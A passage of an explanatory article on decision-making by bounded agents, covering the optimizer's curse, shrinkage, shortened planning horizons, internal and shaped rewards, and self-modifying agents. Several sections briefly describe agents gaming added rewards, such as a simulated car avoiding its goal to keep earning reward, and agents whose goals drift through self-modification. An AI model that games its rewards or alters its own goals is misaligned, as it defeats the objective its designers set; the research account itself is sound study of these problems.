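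The size of the effect depends on the number of options. In the table below, every option has a true value of 0, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.9% |

If the agent also has an option that it knows to be worth exactly 1, it should take that option every time. But if it goes by its estimates, it turns the option down 40% of the time when there are three uncertain options, 82% of the time when there are ten, and almost always when there are a hundred. An agent that only had time to look at three of the uncertain options would do much better than one that looked at all hundred.

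The agent overrates its choice most when the options have equal value. If three options are really worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. These figures come from *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error. With gaps of 3 between the true values, the agent picks the best option 98% of the time and overrates its choice by only 0.07 on average.

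Errors that all the options share also do less harm. Several plans for developing an oil field may rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but their ranking stays the same. When the errors are perfectly correlated and equal in size, the curse disappears.

The curse makes the agent overestimate the value of the option it picks, but this doesn't always lead to a bad choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent has no other information about the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The curse can lead to a bad choice when the agent compares the inflated estimate with something it knows more precisely, as in the example above, or when some estimates are less reliable than others.

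### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of options of a certain kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ². The agent's estimate v is the true value μ plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given v is proportional to the product of the prior density and the density of the error:

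exp(−(μ − m)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(v − μ)² / 2τ²)

This product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. To find the peak, we set the derivative of the combined exponent to zero, which gives (μ − m)/σ² = (v − μ)/τ². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = m + [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (v − m)

The correction is called shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. The fraction in brackets is the variance in true values divided by the total variance of the estimates. When the errors are small compared with the differences in true value, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. As those differences shrink relative to the errors, the fraction approaches 0 and the agent should mostly ignore the estimate.

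When the estimates are equally reliable and the options share a prior, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. When reliability differs, shrinkage can reverse the choice. Suppose a firm is choosing between two projects of the same type, and the true values of such projects have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. The firm has a rough estimate for project A, with an error variance of 400, and a careful one for project B, with an error variance of 25.

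| | Estimate | Share of the deviation kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 70 | 100/500 = 0.2 | 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 54 |
| Project B | 62 | 100/125 = 0.8 | 50 + 0.8 × 12 = 59.6 |

Direct maximization on the raw estimates picks A. The firm should pick B, and choosing A costs it 5.6 in expectation.

Removing a known bias from the estimates does not replace this correction. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) describes a case with twenty options. Ten vary widely in true value, with a standard deviation of 4, and their estimates are 2 too high on average but otherwise accurate. The other ten vary little, with a standard deviation of 1, and their estimates are almost unbiased but have a huge random error, with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent subtracts the average bias from each estimate, the option it chooses is worth about 0.40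 less on average, because it more often picks an option with an unreliable estimate. Shrinkage would avoid this by keeping 94% of each deviation in the first group and only 1% in the second.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also prove that an agent who picks the option with the highest corrected estimate has an expected disappointment of zero, whatever the shape of the distributions. Each option's corrected estimate is already its average true value given all the estimates the agent sees. The choice depends only on those same estimates, so the agent learns nothing new from knowing which option ranked highest.

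### What it takes to be immune

Some Bayesians conclude that a proper Bayesian is not subject to the curse. The statistician Philip Dawid observed in 1994 that the probabilities an agent should hold after seeing all the data are the same whether it chose what to look at in advance or because of the data. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn 2008) illustrates this with a simulated test of ten drugs. The true effects have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of 4, so the agent should estimate each true effect as a fifth of the measured effect. Senn drew 500 drugs at random and another 500 because they had the highest measurement of their ten. The right fraction was 0.19 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. The estimate for a top-ranked drug therefore needs no reduction beyond what any drug with the same measurement would get.

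The reply is correct, but it assumes that the agent has the right prior. In Senn's simulation, the agent knows the mean and spread of the whole population of drugs before the test. The results for the other nine drugs don't matter because they are a small sample from a population the agent already knows completely.

Senn then supposes that the drugs belong to a chemical class, and that classes differ in their average effect. The other results now matter, because they are evidence about the class. In one example, a test covers 100 drugs from one class, and the errors have half the variance of the true effects. The top drug has a measured effect of 3, and the rest average 1. If classes don't differ, the corrected estimate for the top drug is 2. If all the variation is between classes, so that drugs in a class are equally good, Senn's formula gives about 1.0. If a quarter of the variation is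 between classes, it gives about 2.2. The same data can therefore give different estimates depending on how alike the drugs in a class are, and an agent that has studied only one class has little evidence about that.

According to *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025), several statisticians agree that the Bayesian's apparent immunity is an artifact of priors that treat the true values as independent. This is a little too strong, because Senn's formula for related drugs also gives the same answer whether a drug came top or the agent picked it beforehand, provided the agent uses all the results. The size of the correction does depend on the assumption of independence, and an agent that gets this assumption wrong can still expect to be disappointed.

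Getting the prior right takes a lot of data. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, writes that checking a normal prior for drug effects against experience would take the true effects of dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of drugs. A vague prior leaves the effect of any one drug uncertain, but it specifies very precisely how effects are distributed across drugs.

Some of the errors in a bounded agent's estimates also come from its own unfinished calculations. Schwarz's ideally coherent agent has no such errors. To correct for them, a bounded agent would have to treat its own results as noisy evidence, estimate how noisy they are, and then work out what the evidence implies, which Liu showed can itself be intractable. The immunity of a full Bayesian therefore doesn't give a bounded agent a procedure for solving the problem.

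Even rough priors can correct much of the bias that comes from selecting the best estimate. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts in California, most of which went to the lowest bidder. A bid is an estimate of what the job will cost, so here the curse appears as a cost overrun. The winning bids added up to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of 11.1%. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö measured how much bids underestimated costs in general by using 131 contracts with only one bidder, where there was nothing to select. They attributed 24% of the overrun to this general tendency and 67% to selection, and left the rest unexplained. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0 to 45% and 49 to 82%.

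Using shrunken bids as forecasts would have cut the overrun to 0.9%. But this required the mean and spread of true costs for each contract, which nobody could know until the work was finished. The state's engineers had made their own cost estimates, though, and using these as the prior means would have cut the overrun to 2.3%. The correction would mainly have improved the budget, not the choice of contractor, because it shrinks all the bids for a contract by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale and so leaves their order unchanged.

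Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities for the Bayesian correction would come from and proposes a method that needs no prior. The agent sets a standard and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet it. It scores each option by subtracting the standard from the estimate and dividing by the typical size of the error. If the firm needs a project worth at least 55, project A scores (70 − 55)/20 = 0.75 and project B scores (62 − 55)/5 = 1.4, so it picks B. If it needs at least 60, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, so it picks A. The agent no longer needs to know how true values are distributed, but it still needs to know how unreliable each estimate is and to have a reason for its choice of standard.

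### Planning ahead with an inaccurate model

A plan contains many choices, and the curse can affect each one. Gelman describes a decision tree in which the agent doesn't know which branch it will end up on, so it picks the option with the higher estimate on every branch and averages the results. Each figure in the average is too high, so the estimated value of the whole tree is too. This suggests that an agent with an unreliable model of the world may do better by planning less far ahead, which is true in some settings.

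Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this in Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step the agent chooses an action, which brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of all future rewards, with each reward's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. It is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and one step when γ = 0.

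Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor in the objective function, which is fixed, from the one the agent uses for planning, which may be set lower. Lowering it gives the agent an internal utility function that gives less weight to the future than the objective function does. If the agent knew the true transition probabilities, this could save computation, but it would otherwise either make no difference or hurt. However, the agent has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of observations.

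The explanation is overfitting, which happens when someone chooses from so many candidates that the winner fits chance features of the data instead of the underlying pattern. Jiang and colleagues held the rewards fixed and counted the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At a horizon of one step, there is only one such policy if there are no ties, because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Lengthening the horizon can add policies to this set but never removes any. If the horizon is long enough, and unless the agent can get the top reward in every state, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With ten states and two actions, the number of candidates grows from 1 to at least 256. As with the hundred options above, having more candidates makes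 it more likely that the winner is chosen because of an error.

Their main theorem bounds how much the agent can lose, compared with the best policy, when both are judged by the true horizon. Write H* for the true horizon, H for the planning horizon, R for the largest possible reward per step, N for the number of candidate policies at horizon H, and n for the number of observations of each action in each state. If the agent knows the rewards and none are negative, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

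loss ≤ R × [(H* − H) + 2H² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)]

The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as H approaches H*. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows with the horizon and shrinks as the agent gathers more data. The sum can therefore be lowest at a horizon shorter than the true one, and the best horizon gets longer as the agent learns more.

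The bound explains the trade-off but is far too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a true horizon of 100, no policy can lose more than 100. With 20 observations of each action in each state and 95% confidence, the bound is lowest at a horizon of one step, where it is 99.8.

### How much a shorter horizon helps

The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes of this size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each process, they simulated agents that had seen 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions, using 1,000 data sets for each number of sequences. Every agent computed the exact optimal policy for its estimated model, so none of its losses came from failing to find the maximum. Loss first fell and then rose as the planning horizon grew. The best discount factor increased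 with the amount of data, but even with 50 sequences it averaged no more than about 0.65. That corresponds to a horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor.

That average probably exaggerates the case for short horizons. Several discount factors often lead to the same policy, and the researchers broke such ties at random, so a low value recorded as best may be no better than a high one. The random environments also favour short-sighted agents, since each action can lead to half of all the states and its effects soon fade. The loss curves, which don't depend on the tie-breaking, show that a discount factor of 0.99 did relatively badly when data were scarce and a low one did relatively badly when data were plentiful.

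An agent can find a suitable horizon from its own data. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts and used two of them to plan at various horizons. They then scored each policy on a model built from the third part, using the true discount factor, and repeated this with each part held back in turn. At every amount of data, the horizon with the best average score did nearly as well as the best of the fixed horizons they compared it with. The method can still fail, because the scoring model also contains errors.

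A second experiment shows that limited computing power can cause the same kind of error. The agent had an accurate model of a problem called RockSample, which was too large to solve exactly, so it estimated the value of each action by simulating possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, the agent earned the most reward by looking an intermediate number of steps ahead. The best number of steps rose with the number of simulations.

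*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that planning with a shorter horizon is a kind of shrinkage. An agent can mix its estimated transition probabilities with a uniform guess that every state is equally likely to come next. The guess adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it can't affect the choice. Mixing it in only reduces the weight on the estimate, as lowering the discount factor does. Planning with a discount factor of 0.66 therefore gives the same policy as planning with 0.99 and a mixture of one-third uniform guess and two-thirds estimate. If the agent has seen each action equally often in every state, this is exactly what a Bayesian with a certain uniform prior would do.

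Short horizons don't always help, partly because a uniform prior may be a poor one. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) found that the benefit depends on how much data the agent has, how the data are spread over the states, and how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

### When the agent sees only part of its situation

An agent often can't tell which state it is in. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, argue that this strengthens the case for short horizons. They split the agent's loss into the part that short-sightedness would cause even with a perfect model and the part caused by errors in the model. Their bounds on both parts get smaller when the agent's actions have less influence on the next state, and when the states differ less in value. An agent that can't tell some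 states apart has less control over what it will observe next, and it may also see smaller differences in value.

To test this, they generated 10,000 random decision processes with ten states and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinguishable observations. For each version they found the discount factor above which looking further ahead no longer changes the best policy. This threshold tended to be lower with fewer observations. With a single observation, an agent that ignored the future entirely did as well as any, because the simplified model treats every state behind an observation as equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Actions therefore can't affect the future in that model, though they would still matter in the original process.

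Their other experiment avoids this problem. They trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the agents with the highest discount factor, and so the longest horizon, earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with shorter horizons could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. The experiment covers a single task with ten agents per setting, so it shows that partial observation can favour a shorter horizon but not how often it does.

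Research on larger learned models has found similar limits. A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent's actions will lead to. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that such models could reliably rank an expert's actions above random ones only five to ten steps ahead, which is short compared with the length of the tasks. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of the usual six lowered the planner's score by between 8.8% and 85.8% on three of the tasks, and required at least three times as much computation.

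A planner may also fail on distant goals because of how it scores its predictions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a planner whose success rate fell from 94% to 26% when the goal was 100 steps away instead of 25. The researchers kept the world model and replaced only the scoring function, using a learned measure of how easily the agent could reach the goal from each predicted state. The planner then succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. With a less accurate world model, it succeeded 34% of the time using the new function and 70% using a simpler one, because the predicted states had drifted too far from any the new function could score reliably.

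## Acting on a utility function other than the one that counts

An agent that plans over a shorter horizon than the true one is acting on an internal utility function that differs from its objective function. A designer can take this idea much further by making the agent also want things that have no value in themselves, such as trying something new or avoiding places it can't predict. Wanting these things might help the agent do better on its objective function.

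Most research on this comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is the utility of a single step. Designers normally use one reward function both to guide the agent's choices and to judge the results. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two uses and defined the optimal reward problem. The designer has an agent A with certain limits, an objective function U and a set R of candidate reward functions, and looks for the candidate that leads this particular agent to the best results:

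r* = the r in R with the highest expected U(h) when A acts on r

Here h is the history of everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime. The agent tries to maximize r, but the designer scores h with U alone.

If R includes the objective reward, r* can't do worse than it, because the designer can always choose the objective reward. It is less clear why any other reward should do better, because, as Sorg points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), an agent that is bad at maximizing one reward function will generally be bad at maximizing others too.

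### Six kinds of agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared six agents that differ in reward function and in other settings, such as how they learn and how far ahead they plan.

| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the objective reward | A | B | C |
| Acts on the best internal reward | D | E | F |

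Moving right or down in the table never lowers the objective score, because each move only gives the designer more to choose from. The gap between B and C is what the limits cost an agent that maximizes the objective directly. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that in many environments E scores strictly higher than B, so that a different reward recovers part of the loss without any extra computing power. C and F score the same, since an agent without limits already gets the most out of the objective reward. (The 2010 paper names E and F at this point, but its reasoning and Sorg's dissertation both imply C and F.)

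Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so the researchers compared A with an approximate version of D. They used an unbounded agent as a reference point where they could build one.

### Searching for food that the agent can't see

One experiment uses a grid of nine squares divided into three dead-end corridors. A simulated bird earns an objective reward of 1 for each worm it eats. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square.

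The bird learns a model of this world by counting how often each action in each observed situation led to each outcome. It then computes the best policy for that model, with no limit on how far ahead it plans. Sorg and colleagues ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the objective reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
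| Acts at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Acts on the best internal reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that tried directly to eat as many worms as possible did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random, because its model treats the current observation as a full description of the world. Once the bird has eaten a worm at the end of a corridor, it estimates from its counts that going there sometimes leads to food. That square will stay empty until the bird has eaten somewhere else, but the current observation contains no record of where it has just looked, so it keeps going back. In Singh and colleagues' test, over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the bird ate 1.09 worms on average before getting permanently stuck.

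The bird already finds the best policy for its model, so planning further ahead would not help. The unbounded agent escapes the trap by remembering which corridors it has checked since its last meal. This requires a larger model, and the resources such a model needs grow quickly with the size of the world.

The best internal reward that the researchers found had two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. The second part, which rewards variety, equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. It is 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically and ate 65% as many worms as the unbounded agent, although its model still predicted food as badly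 as before. Without the small weight on eating, the bird would have eaten only by accident.

### Avoiding places that the agent can't model

In another world, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and the short way between them leads through a dark room two squares long. The bird's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares. In its model, the next location depends only on the current reading and the action, so the bird pools its experience of the two squares. It expects that stepping out of the room will sometimes take it to the far end, so it keeps going in and out on the same side. Acting on the objective reward, it ate 0.0138 worms per step, compared with 0.0044 for a random agent.

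The designed reward gave a weight of 0.267 to eating, −0.963 to being in situations where the bird's predictions had been wrong, and 0.047 to actions the bird had rarely tried. The researchers measured how wrong the predictions were with a running average of the errors, counting overestimates as negative and underestimates as positive. Errors due to chance, such as the one movement in ten that failed at random, mostly cancel out, while systematic errors remain. The small bonus for rarely tried actions gave the bird a reason to build a model, since all its predictions were poor at the start.

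With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The best agent that avoids the room gets about 0.0903. An unbounded agent might do better, since it could keep track of its position in the dark and walk straight through.

The researchers then tried the same bird in a world without a dark room but with a fan, which blew it away from the worm whenever it stood on one square. The bird's model treated its movements as independent of where the worm was, so the bird kept trying to push past the fan. It ate 0.0335 worms per step with the objective reward, 0.0806 with a reward designed for this world, and 0.0782 with the dark-room reward. The reward designed for the windy world also did as well in the dark-room world as the dark-room reward did. The reward had to suit the kind of mistake the model made, but it didn't have to be designed for the world in which the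 model made it.

### When a different reward helps most

To find out how the benefit depends on how severe a limit is, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. Eight steps are enough to reach the worm from anywhere. If the bird plans fewer steps, the worm may be out of range, so all actions look equally good and the bird wanders at random. Rewarding variety makes it search properly until the worm comes into range.

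The internal reward made no difference at a planning depth of zero, because a bird that doesn't plan can't use any reward. It also made no difference at eight or more steps, because the bird could then maximize the objective directly. At depths in between, the best internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. The researchers expect the same pattern for other limits, with the benefit greatest at some intermediate level and disappearing as the agent becomes unbounded. That is a plausible extrapolation, but this was their only experiment that covered the whole range from an agent that can't plan to one that is effectively unbounded.

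Evolution may be a version of the optimal reward problem, with reproductive success as the objective function and an animal's desires as the internal one. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that lived for 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. The best reward function they found made a hungry step less unpleasant if the agent had just opened a box. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps and was ready when the food arrived. It ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating.

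The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a related argument about human beings. If people fully understood how the world works, the best utility function for evolution to give them would just count descendants. Since they don't, they leave more descendants if they want intermediate things like food and sex. The same reasoning could explain why many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. People are not good at telling snakes apart, and learning from experience which ones are dangerous can be fatal.

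### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide an agent, usually called reward shaping, is an old idea that can easily go wrong. Sorg describes an attempt to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal by rewarding it for moving in the right direction. The designers did not penalize it for moving away, so the bicycle rode in circles.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

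added reward = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

When we add up these rewards over H steps, with the usual discounting, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

total added = γ^H φ(final state) − φ(first state)

The agent can't change its first state, and the other term goes to zero as H grows, provided the potentials are bounded. This kind of shaping therefore never changes which policy is best in the long run. If the bicycle approaches the goal and then circles back to where it started, it loses whatever it gained on the approach.

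Because of this guarantee, shaping also can't help the bird that searches for hidden worms. The bird already follows the best policy for its faulty model, and shaping doesn't change that policy. Singh and colleagues conclude that the bird needs a reward that changes its behaviour permanently.

Shaping can do more for an agent that has an accurate model but plans only H steps ahead. The term γ^H φ(final state) then stands in for everything beyond the horizon. If each state's potential equals its true value, the agent chooses as well as an unbounded one. But computing the true values requires solving the whole problem.

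Sorg proved that general rewards can express preferences that shaping can't. If two paths have equal length and equal objective reward, and start and end in the same states but pass through different ones in between, shaping adds the same total to both, whereas a general reward can favour one of them. This matters for planners that examine only a sample of possible futures, because their estimates contain errors all along the path, not just at the end. In Sorg's experiments with such planners, designed rewards outperformed the best shaping potentials.

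A more recent theory gives a different account of why added rewards help. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat what an agent has learned so far as part of its state. If V(s, h) is the value of being in state s with history h, for an agent that learns and explores ideally, it has two components:

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

The first term is the value of opportunity, which is what the position would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet (h₀ is the empty history). The term in brackets is the value of information, the extra reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned. Exploring an empty section of a maze yields no reward but has a positive value of information because it leaves less of the maze to search. Common learning algorithms don't account for this value, and an added reward can make up for that.

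On this view, an added reward misleads the agent when the reward is a poor match for either kind of value. A well-known example is an agent rewarded for seeing things it failed to predict. If it finds a television that changes channels at random, it may watch forever because every picture is unexpected, even though none is useful.

Lidayan and colleagues also extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and never decreases during training, any policy that maximizes the shaped reward will eventually be as close to optimal as one likes. They tested this in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the car was simply rewarded for its distance from the lowest point, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the rewards. Using distance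 as an ordinary potential avoided this problem but didn't speed up learning. With a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, the car sooner learned to reach the goal and kept reaching it.

A guarantee like this is useful if the agent will eventually be able to find the optimal policy, because the added rewards can help it early on and then stop mattering. But the bird in the hidden-food world never overcomes its limit. The worm keeps moving, so the bird must keep exploring all its life, and a reward for variety that faded away would leave it stuck again.

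### What it takes to find a good reward

Finding internal rewards like these can take a lot of computation. For the world with two boxes, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions by simulating agents' lifetimes under each. A designer with that much computing power might do better to let the agent use it to maximize the objective directly.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) responded to this objection by distinguishing weak mitigation, where a better reward function exists, from strong mitigation, where an agent does better even though it uses some of its own limited computation to search for one. Their agents had a critic that adjusted the reward function according to how much objective reward came in, and a planner that chose actions to maximize the reward the critic had set.

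They first tested this in a slightly larger version of the bird's world, giving each agent a fixed amount of computing time per decision. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds, agents that spent some of the time learning a reward did better than agents that spent all of it planning further ahead. With more time, direct maximization did better, and it was optimal at a planning depth of 11 steps. The same trade-off appeared with a more efficient planner in a bigger grid, where the threshold was about 8 milliseconds.

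These results answer the objection only in part, because the researchers had already chosen the ingredients of the reward, such as variety and distance to the food, and the critic only had to find good weights for them. In a task where a taxi had to pick up and deliver passengers, the critic did well when the planner started with an accurate model but failed when the planner had to learn one. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the critic couldn't learn which rewards worked while the planner kept changing.

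The result of one search can also be reused many times. Evolution gives the same desires to a whole species, and some rewards worked in both the dark room and the windy world, which suggests that designers could sometimes reuse rewards too.

Another worry is that most of these worlds are tiny and the researchers built them to show the effect. But the taxi task came from earlier work, and two other experiments also used existing tasks. One was Acrobot, in which a two-part robot arm with a motor only at the elbow has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. Sorg and colleagues found that rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in its representation except the coarsest.

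The other was the board game Othello, which has about 10^28 positions. Bratman and colleagues used a planner that simulates a limited number of continuations before each move, and let a critic learn how much reward to give for holding each of the 64 squares. Learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move at the largest settings, but given equal time, the agent that learned its reward scored higher than the one that didn't. The agents trained and played against a single fixed opponent, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that opponent's weaknesses.

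The optimal reward problem also assumes that the designer knows the objective function and can score every candidate with it. Often, though, the internal reward differs from the objective because the designer cannot fully specify the objective. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent maximizes a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to write down exactly. Such a gap is an error rather than a deliberate choice to improve the results, and it can be large. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) cites a review by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most cautious of these functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers and still count as acceptable.

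### When the agent outgrows its reward

A reward that compensates for a limit may do harm once the limit is gone. Sorg shows how sharp the change can be using a learning agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy to learn, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. If the agent lives for 25,000 steps, it has too little time to benefit from fishing, and the best reward function rewards it for eating worms and penalizes it for eating fish. If it lives for 26,000 steps, the best reward function does the reverse.

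An agent with the first reward function ranks worms and fish in the opposite order from the designer, so it goes on eating worms even if it turns out to have plenty of time to fish. Direct maximization has an advantage here, because an agent that acts on the objective reward gets better results as its limits are relaxed. In this world, however, that agent takes up fishing only if its lifetime is about 40,000 steps or more.

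The hidden-food reward carries the same risk. It weights variety nearly seven times as heavily as eating, so a bird with a perfect model would probably use it to plan longer and more varied tours of the grid instead of eating as often as it could. Lidayan and colleagues warn in general terms that more powerful algorithms may get better at finding behaviour that earns added rewards at the expense of the real ones.

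One remedy is to keep changing the reward as the agent changes. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a construction that starts with a learner choosing actions at random. The designer penalizes the worst action and rewards all the others equally. Once the learner drops that action, the designer penalizes the second-worst as well, and so on. The reward always fits the learner's current policy, but the designer has to know in advance which actions are bad. The critics in Bratman's agents don't need this knowledge because they use the objective reward the agent earns, but they have to keep using computing time on the search.

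### Agents that can rewrite themselves

In the cases so far, a designer or a critic used the objective function to choose the reward. An agent might also be able to change its own utility function, or any other part of its program. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that a rational agent would avoid changing its goals, because a future version of itself with different goals would be less likely to achieve its present ones. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this claim. If an agent maximizes expected utility perfectly and judges every change by its current utility function, then being able to modify itself does no harm.

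Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied imperfect agents in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. In their model, the agent chooses both an action and its next policy at every step, and that policy may pursue a different goal. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor γ, so its expected discounted utility from any step onward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

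They considered four imperfections and calculated how much of this future utility, measured from step t onwards, the agent could lose in the worst case. The examples in the table use a true discount factor of 0.99, which makes the maximum future utility 100, and an error ε of 0.01.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses suboptimally, with a total shortfall of at most ε at the start | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 1.5 after 500 steps, 100 after about 917 |
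| Has a utility function that is off by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Has probabilities that are off by up to ε per step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Discounts the future too heavily | depends only on the two discount factors | 87 if the agent uses 0.9 |

Only the first bound grows with time, and it grows exponentially. Suppose that the policy in use at step t will lose an amount δ of future utility, as measured at that step. Discounting reduces this loss to γ^(t−1) × δ as measured at the first step. The agent started out within ε of the best possible result, so γ^(t−1) × δ can be at most ε, and δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1). This limit allows a very large loss if it comes late enough. An agent that overlooks small differences in value can therefore adopt a policy that will be disastrous in the distant future, because discounting makes the disaster look small now. Tětek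 and colleagues constructed agents that come close to this bound.

In the other three cases, the agent has some inaccurate knowledge but maximizes perfectly. It would never switch to a policy it judges to be worse, however far off the consequences are. It can lose no more than it would have lost without the ability to modify itself, and the loss doesn't build up over time.

The other imperfections can still be harmful. A probability error of one percentage point per step already allows a loss of almost everything, and even if the bound is too high by a factor of two, the loss could be about half. The choice between the agents in the table should depend on how long they will run. The agent that chooses suboptimally has by far the lowest bound for the first 500 steps, but the highest after about 917.

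Whether the exponential loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the objective function itself discounts at the rate γ, the agent's total loss, discounted to the first step, never exceeds ε, and the late disaster is unimportant. But designers often use a discount factor only to make planning manageable, while caring about later steps just as much. In that case the loss matters. A shorter planning horizon can protect an agent from errors in its model, as experiments by Jiang and colleagues showed, but it also makes this loss happen sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the agent could lose all its future utility after about 66 steps.

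The theorem gives the worst case for an agent that can rewrite itself completely at every step, with nobody to correct it. It doesn't show that a typical agent would deteriorate nearly this fast, and Tětek and colleagues note that the analysis could be quite different if the errors were random.

It also doesn't show that changing one's internal utility function is a mistake. Bratman's agents did so all the time and got more reward as a result. Their critics could change the planner's utility function, but they always evaluated the change by an objective reward that neither the critic nor the planner could alter. The self-modifying agent has no such fixed standard, because a new policy also takes over the choice of the next one. Knowing that it makes mistakes wouldn't necessarily help the agent, since it would reason about them with the same faulty procedure.

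## Standards of rationality for agents who cannot compute the best act

An agent that can't find the best act can still choose in better or worse ways. If rationality requires picking the act with the highest expected utility, all of these ways fail, so that standard does little to distinguish them. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have therefore proposed standards that a bounded agent can meet. They disagree about whether meeting such a standard means maximizing something and, if so, what.

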